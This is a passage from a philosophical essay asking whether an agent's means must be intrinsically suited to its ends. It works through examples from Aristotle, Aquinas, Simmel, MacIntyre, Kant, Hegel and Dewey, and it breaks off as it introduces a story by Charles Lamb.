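# Must an Agent's Means Be Intrinsically Suited to Its Ends?

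## What it means for a means to fit an end

Instrumental rationality is the disposition to take suitable means to one's ends, a definition that closely follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Someone who wants to drive in a nail shows it by picking up a hammer rather than a sponge. On almost any account it is an indispensable part of practical reason, the part of reason that deals with what to do, and some philosophers have held that it is the whole. The definition leaves open what makes a means suitable. It may be enough that the means achieves the end, or the means itself may need some feature that matches it to that particular end, roughly as a key matches a lock.

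A traveller must reach an island by Monday and can go by ferry or by plane. The plane is certain to get her there in any weather, while the ferry will get her there only if the sea is calm, which has a probability of 0.9. Both look like reasonable means to her end, though the plane is surer, and nothing about either vehicle has much to do with this island or with Monday.

### Ends and means

An end is what an agent is trying to bring about or do. In *The Good of Man* (Gifford Archives), a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined an end as anything for the sake of which a person acts. He called an end intermediate if the person wants it for the sake of something further, and ultimate if she does not. To find the ultimate end, one keeps asking for her reasons, not the causes of her behaviour, until she has no further answer.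 The traveller's arrival is probably an intermediate end. She may want to be on the island for a wedding, and want to be at the wedding for no further reason.

Philosophers use "end" both for an action, such as lighting a room, and for a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. The difference matters when a person cares about performing the action as well as about its result, but for many purposes it can be ignored.

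A means is whatever helps to bring an end about. Flicking a switch causes the room to light up. Playing one bar of a sonata helps to bring about the playing of the sonata by being part of it. Vaccination helps a child finish the school year by preventing an illness that might have stopped her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, which gives these examples, also includes meeting preconditions, as when someone registers for a conference in order to attend. Registering and vaccinating can both be counted as removing obstacles, since an unmet precondition is a sort of obstacle. An action can also help an end in one way and hurt it in another. Von Wright imagined a man who loves games and plays them all day. Playing is part of his happiness, but it is also wrecking his happiness through its effects on his education, his duties and perhaps his health.

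A means need not be certain to work. The ferry is a means to arriving by Monday even though it may fail. A means is sufficient if taking it secures the end, and necessary if the end will not come about without it. On a calm day, the ferry and the plane are each sufficient and neither is necessary. If a storm stops the ferry and there is no third way across, the plane becomes necessary.

"Means" can also refer to several kinds of thing. In ordinary speech, a means is often a tool, such as a hammer. Philosophers writing about rationality more often have in mind the action that uses the tool, such as swinging the hammer. A means can also be a general capacity. In *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, also in the Gifford Archives, von Wright mentioned the tourist who gets more out of a journey because she knows the language, and the courage that serves a man whenever he faces danger. A capacity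 like courage can exist before the particular ends it serves, and it helps with many of them. An agent's whole reasoning machinery is a means too. The traveller uses hers to reach the island when she finds out that there is a ferry, judges the weather and compares the fares. It is easy to move from one of these senses to another without noticing. A saw must have teeth to cut, but it would take much more argument to establish what a mind must be like to pursue a given goal.

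### What "intrinsic" adds

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has purely because of how it is in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) begins with the standard contrast between mass and weight. A body keeps its mass wherever it goes, while its weight depends on what is pulling on it. The philosopher David Lewis offered a test: if a property is intrinsic, any perfect duplicate of the thing has it too, wherever the duplicate is.

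Suitability is a relation between a tool, a material and a purpose. A saw cuts with its hard steel teeth, which are intrinsic to it in the sense that a perfect copy would have them too. But the saw is suitable only if it is used on wood rather than granite, and only if the person using it wants the wood cut in two.

*Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, from the Gifford Archives, another chapter of von Wright's book, analyses the relation between means and end using the example of a carving knife. When someone calls one knife better than another because it is sharper, the judgment rests on two connections. The first is causal, since a sharper edge gives a smoother slice. Experience might refute this, and for some materials it may even be false. The second is logical, since the smoother-cutting knife is the better one given that this person wants smooth slices. For someone cutting open the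 pages of a book, sharpness is no particular virtue. Fit can also depend on the user. A knife with a small handle may serve a person with small hands better than it serves anyone else doing the same job.

Suitability is still a matter of fact rather than taste. Once the purpose and the user are fixed, the claim that this knife cuts more smoothly is either true or false.

Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, had made a similar point about physical qualities in general in *The Origin of Forms and Qualities* (1666). He imagined the first locksmith making a lock before there was any key. The lock was then just a piece of iron with a certain shape. When the locksmith made the key, the lock gained the capacity to be opened by it, and the key the capacity to open the lock, though nothing had been added to either piece of iron. When he made other keys of different shapes, the lock acquired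 a power to resist them, again without changing. Boyle's other example was gold, which dissolves in the acid mixture aqua regia. The gold that Roman goldsmiths used was the same as ours, although they had never heard of aqua regia.

A defender of intrinsic fit can fairly reply that the key's shape is intrinsic to it. That shape would open any lock of the matching pattern, and a duplicate key on a planet without locks would still have it. This seems right, and it means that suitability always depends partly on what the means is like. But the duplicate has no lock to open and nobody who wants one opened, so the intrinsic properties of a means contribute to its fit but don't fully determine it.

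The word "intrinsic" is also used in discussions of value, where it can cause confusion. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it helps to bring about. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), describe a traditional view on which valuing a thing for its own sake is the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself. Christine Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argued that the contrast between ends and means is different from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may well be good for its own sake, but if it is, that is because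 of its history, which a perfect duplicate would not share. Whether a means must be intrinsically suited to its end is a question about the properties that make it work, not about whether it is valuable for its own sake.

### Three kinds of fit

The weakest kind of fit is causal suitability. A means is causally suitable when its properties enable it to produce the end in the circumstances. The ferry is causally suitable on a calm day but not in a storm, though its hull and engine are the same. Until the traveller knows the weather, she can say only that the ferry has a 0.9 chance of being suitable.

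Whether a means suits an end depends on the facts, not on what the agent believes. If someone wants a gin and tonic and pours petrol from a bottle she believes contains gin, her action makes sense given her beliefs, but her means is still unsuitable. The worth of the end does not matter either. If a madman wants a nuclear war and knows which button will start one, pressing it is a perfectly suitable means to his end.

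Causal suitability is also easy to achieve. Von Wright distinguished being good for a purpose, which means being usable for it at all, from serving the purpose well, which is a matter of degree. Even a poor knife is useful when there is no other. People who call a screwdriver the wrong tool for opening a tin of paint usually mean that another tool would work better, since the screwdriver does get the lid off.

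A means can fit an end more closely by being part of it. Such a constitutive means does not cause the end, and nobody needs an experiment to discover that it fits. For example, playing the opening bar is part of playing a sonata because of what the sonata is. For the same reason, a constitutive means has few substitutes. A pianist who plays some other bar in its place is playing the piece wrongly or playing a different piece.

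Exclusive fit is the strongest kind. It covers cases where a means serves only one end and cases where an end can be achieved by only one means, and either can occur without the other. During a storm, the plane is the traveller's only way to the island, but it could also be used to carry mail. The reverse is usually true of a key, which may open only one lock and have hardly any other use, though a burglar can still open the door without it.

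Ordinary tools give exclusive fit little support. Boyle noted that the sun can harden clay, soften wax, melt butter, ripen fruit and hatch silkworm eggs. He saw no need for a separate power behind each effect, since the same heat was acting on different materials. A knife with a thick, heavy handle can drive in nails. Von Wright pointed out that such a knife is good *as* a hammer without being a good hammer, because a hammer must be able to drive nails and also have roughly the shape of a hammer. This tie between a kind of tool and a purpose may be part of why exclusive fit seems natural, even though things other than hammers can also drive nails.

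The best evidence on the other side is specialisation. Carving knives, paper knives and razors exist because a blade that does one job well often does another badly, and von Wright thought that a paper knife could probably not carve meat at all. He would even distinguish mutton-cutting knives from pork-cutting ones if some knife cut mutton well and pork badly. Specialised tools come closer to serving only one end, but this is a matter of degree, and a knife that is hopeless with pork is no less suitable for mutton than one that carves both.

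### When one means can replace another

Two means can be equally likely to achieve an end and differ in everything else they bring about. Suppose now that the traveller knows the sea will be calm, so the ferry and the plane are equally sure to get her there by Monday. She may still have reason to prefer one of them. The plane may cost four times as much, and the ferry may make her sick or give her an afternoon on deck that she would enjoy.

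So there are two things that "interchangeable" might mean. Two means may be interchangeable for the end, which is to say equally likely to achieve it. Or they may be interchangeable outright, so that swapping one for the other leaves the value of the agent's best plan unchanged once she has counted the costs and side effects. Neither implies the other. With the weather uncertain, the ferry is less likely to get the traveller to the island, but a low enough fare could make up for the one chance in ten of being stranded, and then the two would be interchangeable outright without being equally effective. (Decision theory has a standard way of doing this sum, expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.)

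The English words "poor" and "bad" partly reflect the same distinction. A hammer whose handle keeps breaking is a poor hammer. Von Wright observed that a hammer that drives nails efficiently but damages the wood is more naturally called bad, because it serves its purpose well but has some other feature that we do not want. He also described a man who prefers one of two knives because it belonged to his grandfather. In von Wright's view, this does not make it a better knife, since it cuts no better. Yet the man would lose something if a thief replaced it with an equally sharp one, so for him the two knives are interchangeable for cutting but not in every respect.

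Where the line falls depends on how much the description of the end includes. If the carpenter's purpose is only to drive in nails, the marks on the wood are a side effect, but if it is to drive in nails without marking the wood, the same hammer serves the purpose poorly. If the end included everything the agent cares about, the two kinds of interchangeability would be the same. The claim that any means that achieves the end is as good as any other is therefore far more plausible when the end includes the price and the seasickness than when it is only to reach the harbour.

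The question whether a means must be intrinsically suited to its end combines three questions. Must a means have properties that let it produce the end? Must it be special to that end, so that it would serve no other end or no other means would serve in its place? And is anything lost when one adequate means replaces another? A traveller can consistently say that a ferry needs a sound hull and a calm sea to reach an island, deny that it is specially suited to that island, and still mind a great deal about having to fly instead.

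## The argument that every instrument needs an aptness of its own

The view that a means must by its own nature suit its end has a long history. Aristotle used saws, axes and flutes to explain why living bodies have the parts they have. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, used the saw and the axe to explain how water could help to cleanse a soul. Neither was writing about instrumental rationality or set out a step-by-step argument for intrinsic fit, but their remarks supply the premises for one. Those premises are mostly true, at least of ordinary tools, but it is easy to draw a stronger conclusion than they support.

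### Carpenters, flutes and saws

Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, complained that earlier philosophers put souls into bodies without explaining what a body had to be like to receive one. They wrote as if any soul could enter any body, as happens in the Pythagorean myths. He thought this as absurd as saying that carpentry could embody itself in flutes, since "each art must use its tools, each soul its body". Behind the comparison was a general view about causes. When one thing acts on another, Aristotle held, the two must have something in common, and each must have a nature that allows the interaction. (The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, invites a similar complaint about minds.)

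Aristotle's comparison is persuasive, since nobody would try to build a table with flutes, but it is easy to read too much into it. He wrote of an art's tools in the plural, and carpentry has dozens. A carpenter could use a wooden flute to stir the glue, but she could not carry on the whole trade with flutes, because she could not saw, plane or drill with them.

In the *Physics*, Aristotle reasoned from a tool's end back to its material. A saw is for sawing, and it cannot saw unless it is made of iron, so if there is to be a saw, there must be iron. This is hypothetical necessity, meaning that something is necessary if a certain goal is to be reached. Iron in the ground does not have to become a saw, and a lump of iron will not cut anything.

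At the close of the same chapter, Aristotle filled in the intermediate steps. If sawing is a certain kind of dividing, it requires teeth of a certain kind, and teeth of that kind require iron. He reasoned in the same way about an axe, which must be hard if it is to split wood and, if hard, must be bronze or iron. Even in Aristotle's own example, then, the end determines that the tool must be hard but leaves some choice of material.

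How much choice of means an agent has also depends on which end she starts from. Someone who wants to saw a plank needs a tool with teeth, because sawing is roughly cutting with teeth. Someone who only wants two shorter pieces of wood could use an axe, if she didn't mind a ragged edge. The saw looks indispensable in Aristotle's example partly because he described the end as sawing.

Aristotle also warned against explaining things in the opposite direction. Suppose someone claimed that a house wall comes about because heavy things sink and light things rise, so that the stones settle at the bottom, with earth above them and wood on top. He agreed that the wall needs these materials, but said they explain it only as its material. The wall is there to shelter and protect things. His warning also applies to finding the purpose already present in the means, since the load-bearing stone a builder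 needs for a house would also do for a well.

### What the axe contributes

In *Question 62. The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*, part of New Advent's English text of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asked whether a sacrament such as baptism can cause grace. One objection was that water is physical, and nothing physical can act on a soul. Aquinas replied that an instrument has two actions. Its proper action comes from its own form, and its instrumental action comes from the power of the person using it. An axe cuts because it is sharp, but it makes a couch because a craftsman is guiding it.

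The axe can make the couch only by cutting, so the two actions do not happen one after the other. If the axe were blunt, the craftsman's skill would not help unless he found another tool. Aquinas thought that baptismal water worked similarly, cleansing the soul through its ordinary action of washing the body.

Aquinas drew another distinction, which gives less support to the idea of intrinsic fit. A principal cause acts by its own power and makes its effect resemble itself, as fire makes other things hot. An instrument doesn't make its effect resemble itself. Aquinas said that a couch is like the art in the craftsman's mind, not like the axe used to make it. So a tool can be essential to producing something without having any of the product's design in it.

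In New Advent's *Question 45. The mode of emanation of things from the first principle*, from an earlier part of the *Summa*, Aquinas used the idea of a proper action to argue that God alone can create. Avicenna, the Persian philosopher, had held that the first thing God created went on to create another. Peter Lombard, whose theology textbook Aquinas knew well, had held that God could lend a creature the power to create, so that it would act as God's instrument. Aquinas rejected both views. He argued that an instrument shares in its user's action only if, through something proper to itself, it helps to prepare the effect, as a saw does by cutting wood. But creation in the strict sense starts from nothing, so an instrument would have nothing to prepare.

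Even a reader who doesn't share Aquinas's theology can see how the principle lets him rule out an instrument without trying it, by asking what would be left for the instrument to contribute. He also argues that if an instrument achieved nothing through what is proper to it, it would be "used to no purpose", and particular jobs would not call for particular instruments. Anyone can check that they do. A carpenter who wants to cut a plank, for example, chooses a saw over a hammer.

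### The argument in steps

Put together, these remarks suggest the following argument.

1. An instrument contributes to an end only through an action of its own.
2. What action it can contribute follows from its own nature.
3. So not every thing can serve every end.
4. So a means must be intrinsically adapted to its end.

The numbered form is a reconstruction. Steps 1 and 2 stay close to Aquinas, and step 3 generalises Aristotle's complaint about carpentry and flutes. Elsewhere Aquinas says that people use an instrument because it is adapted to a certain effect, which sounds like step 4. How much he concedes there depends on what "adapted" means.

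Step 1 is plausible for saws and axes but less secure for means in general, and Aquinas himself described an awkward case. Some theologians compared the sacraments to a leaden coin that a man presents to receive a hundred pounds, because the king has commanded it. The king's will brings the money about, not any operation of the coin's own. Aquinas concluded that such a coin is merely a sign, and he rejected the comparison because, on the authority of many saints, the sacraments cause grace as well as signifying it. But the man does get his hundred pounds, which Aquinas did not deny, so handing over the coin is a very good means in the ordinary sense of something that helps to bring an end about.

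A defender of step 1 could answer that the coin does contribute something, because the treasurer has to see and recognise it, and he could not recognise a puff of smoke. That seems right, and it may be enough to keep step 1 literally true. But the contribution is slight, since the king could equally have told his treasurer to pay whoever brought a wooden button.

The trouble with step 2 is the word "nature". Mary Sirridge's *As It Is, It Is an Ax* (1997), a study of medieval commentaries on Aristotle, quotes a passage in which Aristotle imagines that an axe is a natural body. Being an axe would then be its substance and its soul, and if it lost that soul it would be an axe in name only. But an axe is not a natural body. It cuts because a smith gave a piece of metal an edge. So whatever one says about organisms, step 2 should not suggest that a tool has an inner nature directing it towards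 its work. The step is safest if "nature" just means the properties a thing has, however it came to have them. Even then, what a tool can do also depends on the material it is used on, as Aristotle's remark about interaction would lead one to expect.

Step 3 is true, but it doesn't follow from the first two. If everything could by its nature perform every action, steps 1 and 2 would still hold, because each thing would contribute through its own action and that action would follow from its nature. But step 3 would be false, because each thing would serve every end. The argument needs the further premise that some things lack a power that some end requires. This is easy to supply, since a sponge, for example, can't cut wood.

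Step 3 is then a weak claim. Suppose we have an iron saw, a bronze saw and a sponge, and three jobs: cutting the parts for a bench, cutting the parts for a door and washing the floor. Either saw can do both cutting jobs, and the sponge can wash the floor, so five of the nine pairings of tool and job work and four fail. Step 3 would be true even if only one failed. It could also be true if every job had several suitable tools and every tool suited several jobs.

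Whether step 4 follows depends on what "intrinsically adapted" means. It might mean only causal suitability, which the argument does support, at least for tools. It might also mean that someone made the means with this end in view. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *Philosophy of money*, took this to be a mark of tools, because their end determines their form beforehand, whereas people find natural objects and only later put them to use. But a stick from the forest floor can knock down an apple just as well as a pole made for the purpose, so a means need not have been made for its end. Finally, "intrinsically adapted" might mean exclusive fit, but nothing in the first three steps supports that.

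### One saw, many benches

A bronze saw and an iron saw can cut the same plank. The bronze saw may be slower and need sharpening more often, so a carpenter who has both will probably choose the iron one. That doesn't make bronze unsuitable, because cutting the plank only requires an edge that is hard enough and has the right sort of teeth.

Aquinas's distinction between the two actions explains why a tool must contribute something of its own and why the same tool can still serve many ends. The bench gets its form from the carpenter's plan, while the saw supplies the cutting. The carpenter can therefore make a bench and then a door with the same saw, changing only the plan. If the saw had to contain something of the bench, she might need another saw for the door.

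The defender might make the weaker claim that a saw is intrinsically suited to cutting, even if it isn't intrinsically suited to making benches. This is partly right, since a saw cuts in every project and its teeth explain how. But the carpenter's end was the bench, and how well saws cut doesn't settle which of several cutting tools she should use. Someone who thinks that means are often interchangeable can accept that every saw must be able to cut.

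A better case for the defender is a tool that contains part of the design. A star-shaped biscuit cutter makes stars, and the cook can't make a round biscuit with one press of it, whatever the plan. Here the product does resemble the instrument, contrary to what Aquinas said about the axe and the couch. The same is true of moulds, stamps and stencils. In effect, whoever made the cutter built some of the cook's art into it. The more of the design a tool contains, the fewer designs it can serve. Gandhi takes this further by comparing a means to a seed and its end to a tree.

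Even the biscuit cutter lacks an exclusive fit with its task, though. It will also cut stars out of clay or felt, and a patient cook could cut the biscuits with a knife. The cutter is worth owning because it is fast and cuts a regular shape.

### The hand

If specialised tools are the best evidence for a close fit between means and end, very general tools should be the best evidence against it. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle called the hand a "tool of tools". The hand can serve so many ends that it may have no special aptness for any of them.

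In *On the Parts of Animals*, Aristotle answered people who thought nature had equipped human beings badly, leaving them barefoot, naked and unarmed. Other animals, he said, each have one means of defence and can never put it aside, as if they had to sleep with their sandals on, but human beings can change weapons at will. The hand can be a talon, a hoof or a horn, and also a spear or a sword, because it can grasp and hold all of these.

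He then explained how the hand does this. Its separate fingers can spread apart or close into a single mass, and a person can use them singly, in pairs or in other combinations. Their joints suit them to gripping and pressing. The thumb sits to the side and presses upwards while the fingers press down, so the grip holds like a clamp. Without the thumb, Aristotle thought, the other fingers would be practically useless. It is short and thick because it has to match the strength of several fingers, and a long thumb would be useless. The middle finger is long, like the centre oar in a ship, because a person holds a tool mainly with the middle of the grip.

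This gives the defender a good reply. The hand, like any other tool, works through its own definite properties. Its anatomy explains why it is useful for many purposes, just as a saw's teeth explain why it can cut. Removing whatever makes a hoof suitable for walking would not turn it into a "tool of tools."

But the hand's anatomy is adapted to gripping, which is an early step in rowing, fencing, writing and many other activities. No part of the hand is adapted specifically to fencing. The hand also becomes a spear only when it holds one. Aquinas similarly distinguished the hand, which he called a united instrument because it belongs to the agent, from a stick, a separate instrument that the agent moves with the hand. Much of the hand's range comes from using separate instruments for the specialized part of the work. For example, a person digs slowly with bare hands because they lack a spade's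 blade for cutting soil.

The hand's range also depends on its owner. Anaxagoras, an earlier Greek philosopher, had said that human beings are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle reversed the explanation. He thought nature gives organs to the animals that can use them, just as it makes more sense to give a flute to someone who already plays than to teach flute-playing to someone who happens to own one. Biologists today would not appeal to nature's prudence, and Anaxagoras may have been partly right. Still, the comparison shows that the hand's usefulness doesn't depend only on its own properties. A means that could serve many ends is no more useful than a narrower one to an agent who has only a few ends, or who lacks the skill to pursue the rest.

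Aristotle's account of thinking is a still harder example for step 2. He argued in *On the Soul* that because the mind can think about anything, it must not be mixed with anything that would get in the way. It can have no nature of its own "other than that of having a certain capacity", and before it thinks it is like a writing tablet on which nobody has yet written. If this is right, the mind can think about anything because it has so little character of its own.

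A defender could respond that a blank tablet lacks only writing. It must still have the properties that writing requires, such as the ability to take a mark and keep it, which water lacks. Aristotle himself made an exception for the mind's capacity, and a defender could fairly ask what that capacity depends on. The question is difficult to answer on his theory, because he thought that thinking, unlike seeing, has no bodily organ. Someone who believes that people think with their brains has less reason to treat the mind as a tool without properties.

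### Money

Money is a better candidate than the hand for a means with no special aptness. In Simmel's account, it solves a common problem of exchange. I may want something you own, but you don't want anything I can offer, or we cannot agree on quantities. If I can turn what I have into money and the money into what I want, the difficulty disappears. Simmel compared this to a dynamo converting the force of wind or water into another form of power.

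Simmel called money the purest form of the tool because it has "no inherent relation to the specific purpose" it helps someone to achieve, and so can serve all purposes. He thought other institutions, such as the state and religious rites, were much more closely tied to their purposes. People often take these tools to be valuable in themselves, a mistake they rarely make about money.

He argued that this makes money more valuable. A sum of money is worth as much as any one thing it would buy, plus something extra for the freedom to choose among all the others. There is also freedom about when to choose. Fish caught in summer will not keep until tomorrow, and winter furs are no use yet, but the owner of money can spend it now or wait. A worker, by contrast, can seldom take the skills of one trade into another. If means had to be specially suited to their ends, one would expect a means so indifferent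 to its uses to be a poor one. Simmel's view was that, other things being equal, a tool gains in value as its uses multiply. (Other things often aren't equal, as anyone who has carved a joint of meat with a pocket multi-tool will know.)

A defender of intrinsic fit can point out, first, that money works only through institutions, which have definite properties. Simmel held that a coin is effective because of the social organisations and norms around it, and he quoted the motto on the coins of Malta, *non aes sed fides*, roughly "not bronze but trust". Someone who accepts a coin trusts that it is genuine and that other people will later take it at the same value. No seller has to accept it, except perhaps in payment of an existing debt.

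Money stops working where the trust or institution behind it ends. Simmel mentioned notes that Turkey issued in 1853 for use only in Constantinople, and a period when French paper money was legal tender everywhere except at the seaports. In Darfur, hoes, tobacco and balls of cotton each circulated within a single district, while cloth, cows and slaves were currency in every district. So no actual money has been a means to everything. Simmel was describing money "in its perfected forms", and he listed exceptions even to that, including boycotts and people who refuse on principle to sell. He thought these exceptions matter only when the buyer can find no substitute for what she wants.

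The second part of the defender's reply is that money must eventually be exchanged for some specific good. A traveller who must reach an island cannot get there with money alone. She buys a ticket, which gets her onto the ferry, which carries her over. Simmel described purposive action as a chain of this kind, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes the end, D. The agent needs to know each of these connections. Money belongs in the chain because the ticket office accepts it, and the ferry belongs there because it can cross the sea. Each link must be able to produce the next, but the first need not have any connection to islands in particular.

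Both parts of this reply are correct, and they show that money is causally suitable only where there are people who will accept it and goods that will then serve the buyer's end. This counts against the claim that money has an intrinsic fit with what it buys. Simmel reported that people in some parts of Africa accepted a Maria Theresa thaler, a large silver coin, only if it was white and clean, while people in other parts accepted it only if it was greasy and dirty. Two clean coins that were exactly alike would therefore differ in their suitability as payment if one was in the wrong region. If a thing's "nature" in step 2 means the properties it has in itself, the step is false of money, because what a coin can do for its owner depends largely on other people.

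The coin's own properties still matter to some extent, and Simmel's history suggests when they matter most. Long-distance trade favours a currency that packs a lot of value into a small volume. Strangers who cannot rely on each other's laws want coins that are valuable as metal, as a kind of pledge. In a small and trusting group a mere counter may be enough, and as law and commerce make distant dealings more reliable, the metal can again become less important. Law and trust can partly replace the metal's value because money depends on what people are willing to accept. A leaden axe cannot split oak whatever a king orders, but he can make a leaden coin worth a hundred pounds by instructing his treasurer to honour it.

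## Means that are part of the end or reshape it

A carpenter can make the same bench with an iron saw as with a bronze one, but sometimes changing the means changes the result. A pianist who leaves out the slow movement hasn't played the sonata, and a candidate who takes office by stuffing the ballot boxes hasn't won the election. Cases like these are the best support for the view that means and ends belong together, though some tie the means to the end much more tightly than others.

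### Playing the sonata

Suppose a pianist wants to play a sonata from beginning to end. Playing each bar is a constitutive means, a part of the performance rather than a cause of it, so if she stops halfway through, she has done half of what she set out to do. By contrast, a traveller whose ferry turns back halfway across has not partly achieved her end of arriving, even though she has covered half the distance.

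The traveller would gain from a ferry route that takes half the time, but the pianist would gain nothing by cutting the middle of the sonata to reach the final chord in half the time, because the sonata consists of those notes in that order. Any description of her end that says which piece she wants to play also specifies its notes, so a performance without them could not achieve that end, however much pianos improved.

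This rules out less than it may seem to. The score determines the notes, but the pianist can play a high note with her fourth or fifth finger, and if the sound is the same, she is playing the same sonata. She also needs light to read by, which can come from a lamp or a window. Even an end made up of constitutive means depends on many causal ones, which the agent can swap freely.

Some constitutive means can be replaced. Suppose the traveller reaches her island and wants a pleasant Sunday there, so she walks along the cliffs. The walk is part of her pleasant Sunday, but she could have had one by swimming instead. "A pleasant Sunday" doesn't specify its parts the way "this sonata" does, and a constitutive means is irreplaceable only when the end specifies it.

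The pianist's own end may allow more means than it seems to. A good recording would be enough if she wants her guests to hear the sonata, but not if she wants to play it herself. Someone watching her at the keyboard couldn't tell which she wanted, though he might find out by offering to put on a recording.

### Chess for sweets

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants sweets. He offers her fifty cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and the same again for winning, and promises to play so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as she cares only about the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hoped that in time she would come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic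 imagination, and that if she cheated then, she would defeat only herself.

MacIntyre called the sweets an external good, along with money and status, because there are always other ways to get them. He called the skill and imagination internal goods because people can say what they are only by talking about chess or games like it, and can recognise them only by having played.

The child may make exactly the same moves before and after the change of heart. Playing honestly is only one way to get sweets, since the child could also cheat or probably wash the car, but the child can't play chess well without playing honestly. So the same activity can be a replaceable means to one end and an inseparable part of another.

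MacIntyre allowed that the internal goods of chess might also come from some other game of the same specific kind. How many games would qualify depends on how precisely one describes the good. Tennis also offers competitive intensity, but only chess players can have the pleasure of seeing that giving up a queen will force checkmate in three moves. A defender of MacIntyre could say that a broad description like "competitive intensity" leaves out what players value most, and that people who have never played are poor judges of what that is. This seems right to me only up to a point, since many people give up one game for another and find much the same satisfaction in it.

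If, as his second reason holds, only players can recognise the internal goods of chess, the child can't have been aiming at them, at least not very precisely, when she sat down to her first game. She was playing to get sweets, and she acquired another end by playing.

The American philosopher John Dewey said something similar about school subjects in *Educational Values*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916). He regarded the process of living as the final good, and studies as "ingredients" of that whole rather than steps towards some separate good. He thought that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, as they should poetry, and that it would later be less useful to those who never had. This last claim is a causal prediction, unlike his claim about what a good life consists of, and it may well be false of someone who hated long division but now keeps good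 accounts.

### Parts that serve one another

In a living body, each part seems to be a means to the others. Immanuel Kant discussed this in sections 63 to 66 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), beginning with a looser relation he called external or relative purpose. For example, rivers deposit silt that helps plants grow, and in the far north, reindeer pull people's sledges and the sea brings them driftwood to burn. Kant did not conclude that the reindeer and driftwood are there for the people's sake, because he could not see why people had to live there at all. Someone can also understand how a river deposits silt without knowing that farmers exist.

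Kant thought a tree differed from a watch. A tree produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own sort of material. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree grows leaves, and the leaves sustain the tree, which dies if it is stripped repeatedly. A wheel in a watch can move another wheel but can't make one, and the watch can't replace a missing part. Kant concluded that an organism is a product of nature in which everything is both an end and a means. He thought that people had to think of organisms as purposive in order to study them, without claiming to know that nature had purposes.

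Leaves and hearts seem to be intrinsically suited to their work, if anything is. A heart grows and stays alive only in a body that it helps to keep alive. No tool is so closely related to its product. A bench, for example, plays no part in forming the teeth of the saw used to make it.

But mutually dependent parts can still be replaced. Kant mentioned grafting, in which a gardener sets a bud from one tree into another, which then feeds it. Surgeons replace failing heart valves with valves from pigs, or with mechanical ones made largely of carbon. A mechanical valve isn't a part of the body in Kant's full sense, since the body didn't grow it and can't repair it, but the blood still circulates. Kant's account explains how an organ differs from a tool, but it leaves open whether something else could do the organ's job.

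G. W. F. Hegel admired Kant's distinction and used it to criticise external purpose. In the *Science of Logic* (1812–16), he described ordinary purposive action as imposing an end on materials that are indifferent to it. He objected that the product is then just as external to the purpose as the tools were. Even a house, which may look like an end compared with the builder's tools, is only a means to shelter, because its beams and stones serve their purpose only by bearing loads and slowly wearing away. The agent is left with a series of means, each useful for something further. In a living thing, by contrast, Hegel thought the end is present in the means and maintains itself through them.

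This describes houses accurately, but it is less clear why it should be a defect. Someone who builds a house may want to be warm and dry for no further reason. The series then stops with her, and it doesn't matter that her purpose is external to the beams. Hegel also remarked that a plough is more honourable than the enjoyments it makes possible, because it outlasts them. One reason a plough is worth keeping is that it can be used for more than one harvest.

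Blunden (2016), in *Hegel on Means and Ends*, applies Hegel's account to social movements. A movement that wants to change its society has to work with existing activities and groups. What it achieves may differ from what it wanted, and the changed society then becomes its means to a reformulated end. Blunden finds the same pattern in science, where a new idea at first contradicts existing knowledge, and both change as the science absorbs it. On this reading, a means and an end need not match when the agent sets out, because the agent adjusts the end as the work goes on.

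### The house and the gridiron

Dewey turned this thought into a general theory of value. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that there is no fixed line between ends and means. While an agent is working to bring about a means, that means is her aim, and whatever she achieves becomes a condition of what she does next. A builder's foundations might be the goal of her work in June and a means to her work in July. Dewey called this the continuum of ends and means, and thought nobody could judge an end sensibly without considering what achieving it would require and what else would follow.

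Part of Dewey's case was psychological. In *Means and Ends*, a reply to the revolutionary Leon Trotsky, Dewey (1938) distinguished an end in the sense of an actual outcome from an end-in-view, the agent's idea of that outcome. A man building a house has an idea of it long before the house exists. Dewey considered this idea a means because it directs what the man does, and he thought people should form such ideas by considering which means are likely to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* traces the process back to infancy. A hungry newborn first cries without any purpose, and she can cry in order to be fed only after she discovers that crying brings milk.

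The encyclopedia also describes a woman who likes ice cream but discovers that it makes her ill because she can't digest lactose. She could give it up, take pills with it or buy a lactose-free kind. She decides that the pills would be a nuisance and the lactose-free kind tastes just as good. In Dewey's view, she now wants something different, not just a new way to get what she wanted before, and she understands better why she wants it.

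One could reply that her end never changed, because she had always wanted a pleasant dessert that didn't give her a stomach ache and has merely learned that ordinary ice cream wasn't a means to it. But this credits her with a condition she had never thought of, and we could add such conditions without limit. I think Dewey was right about how people often come to have their ends. Her means may still be replaceable, since once she wants lactose-free ice cream, two brands may suit her equally well.

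Dewey also thought separating ends from means does practical harm. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he warned that people who treat an end as complete in itself, rather than as a guide to present choices, become narrow and in extreme cases fanatical. In *Theory of Valuation*, he illustrated the mistake with a comic story by the English essayist Charles Lamb.

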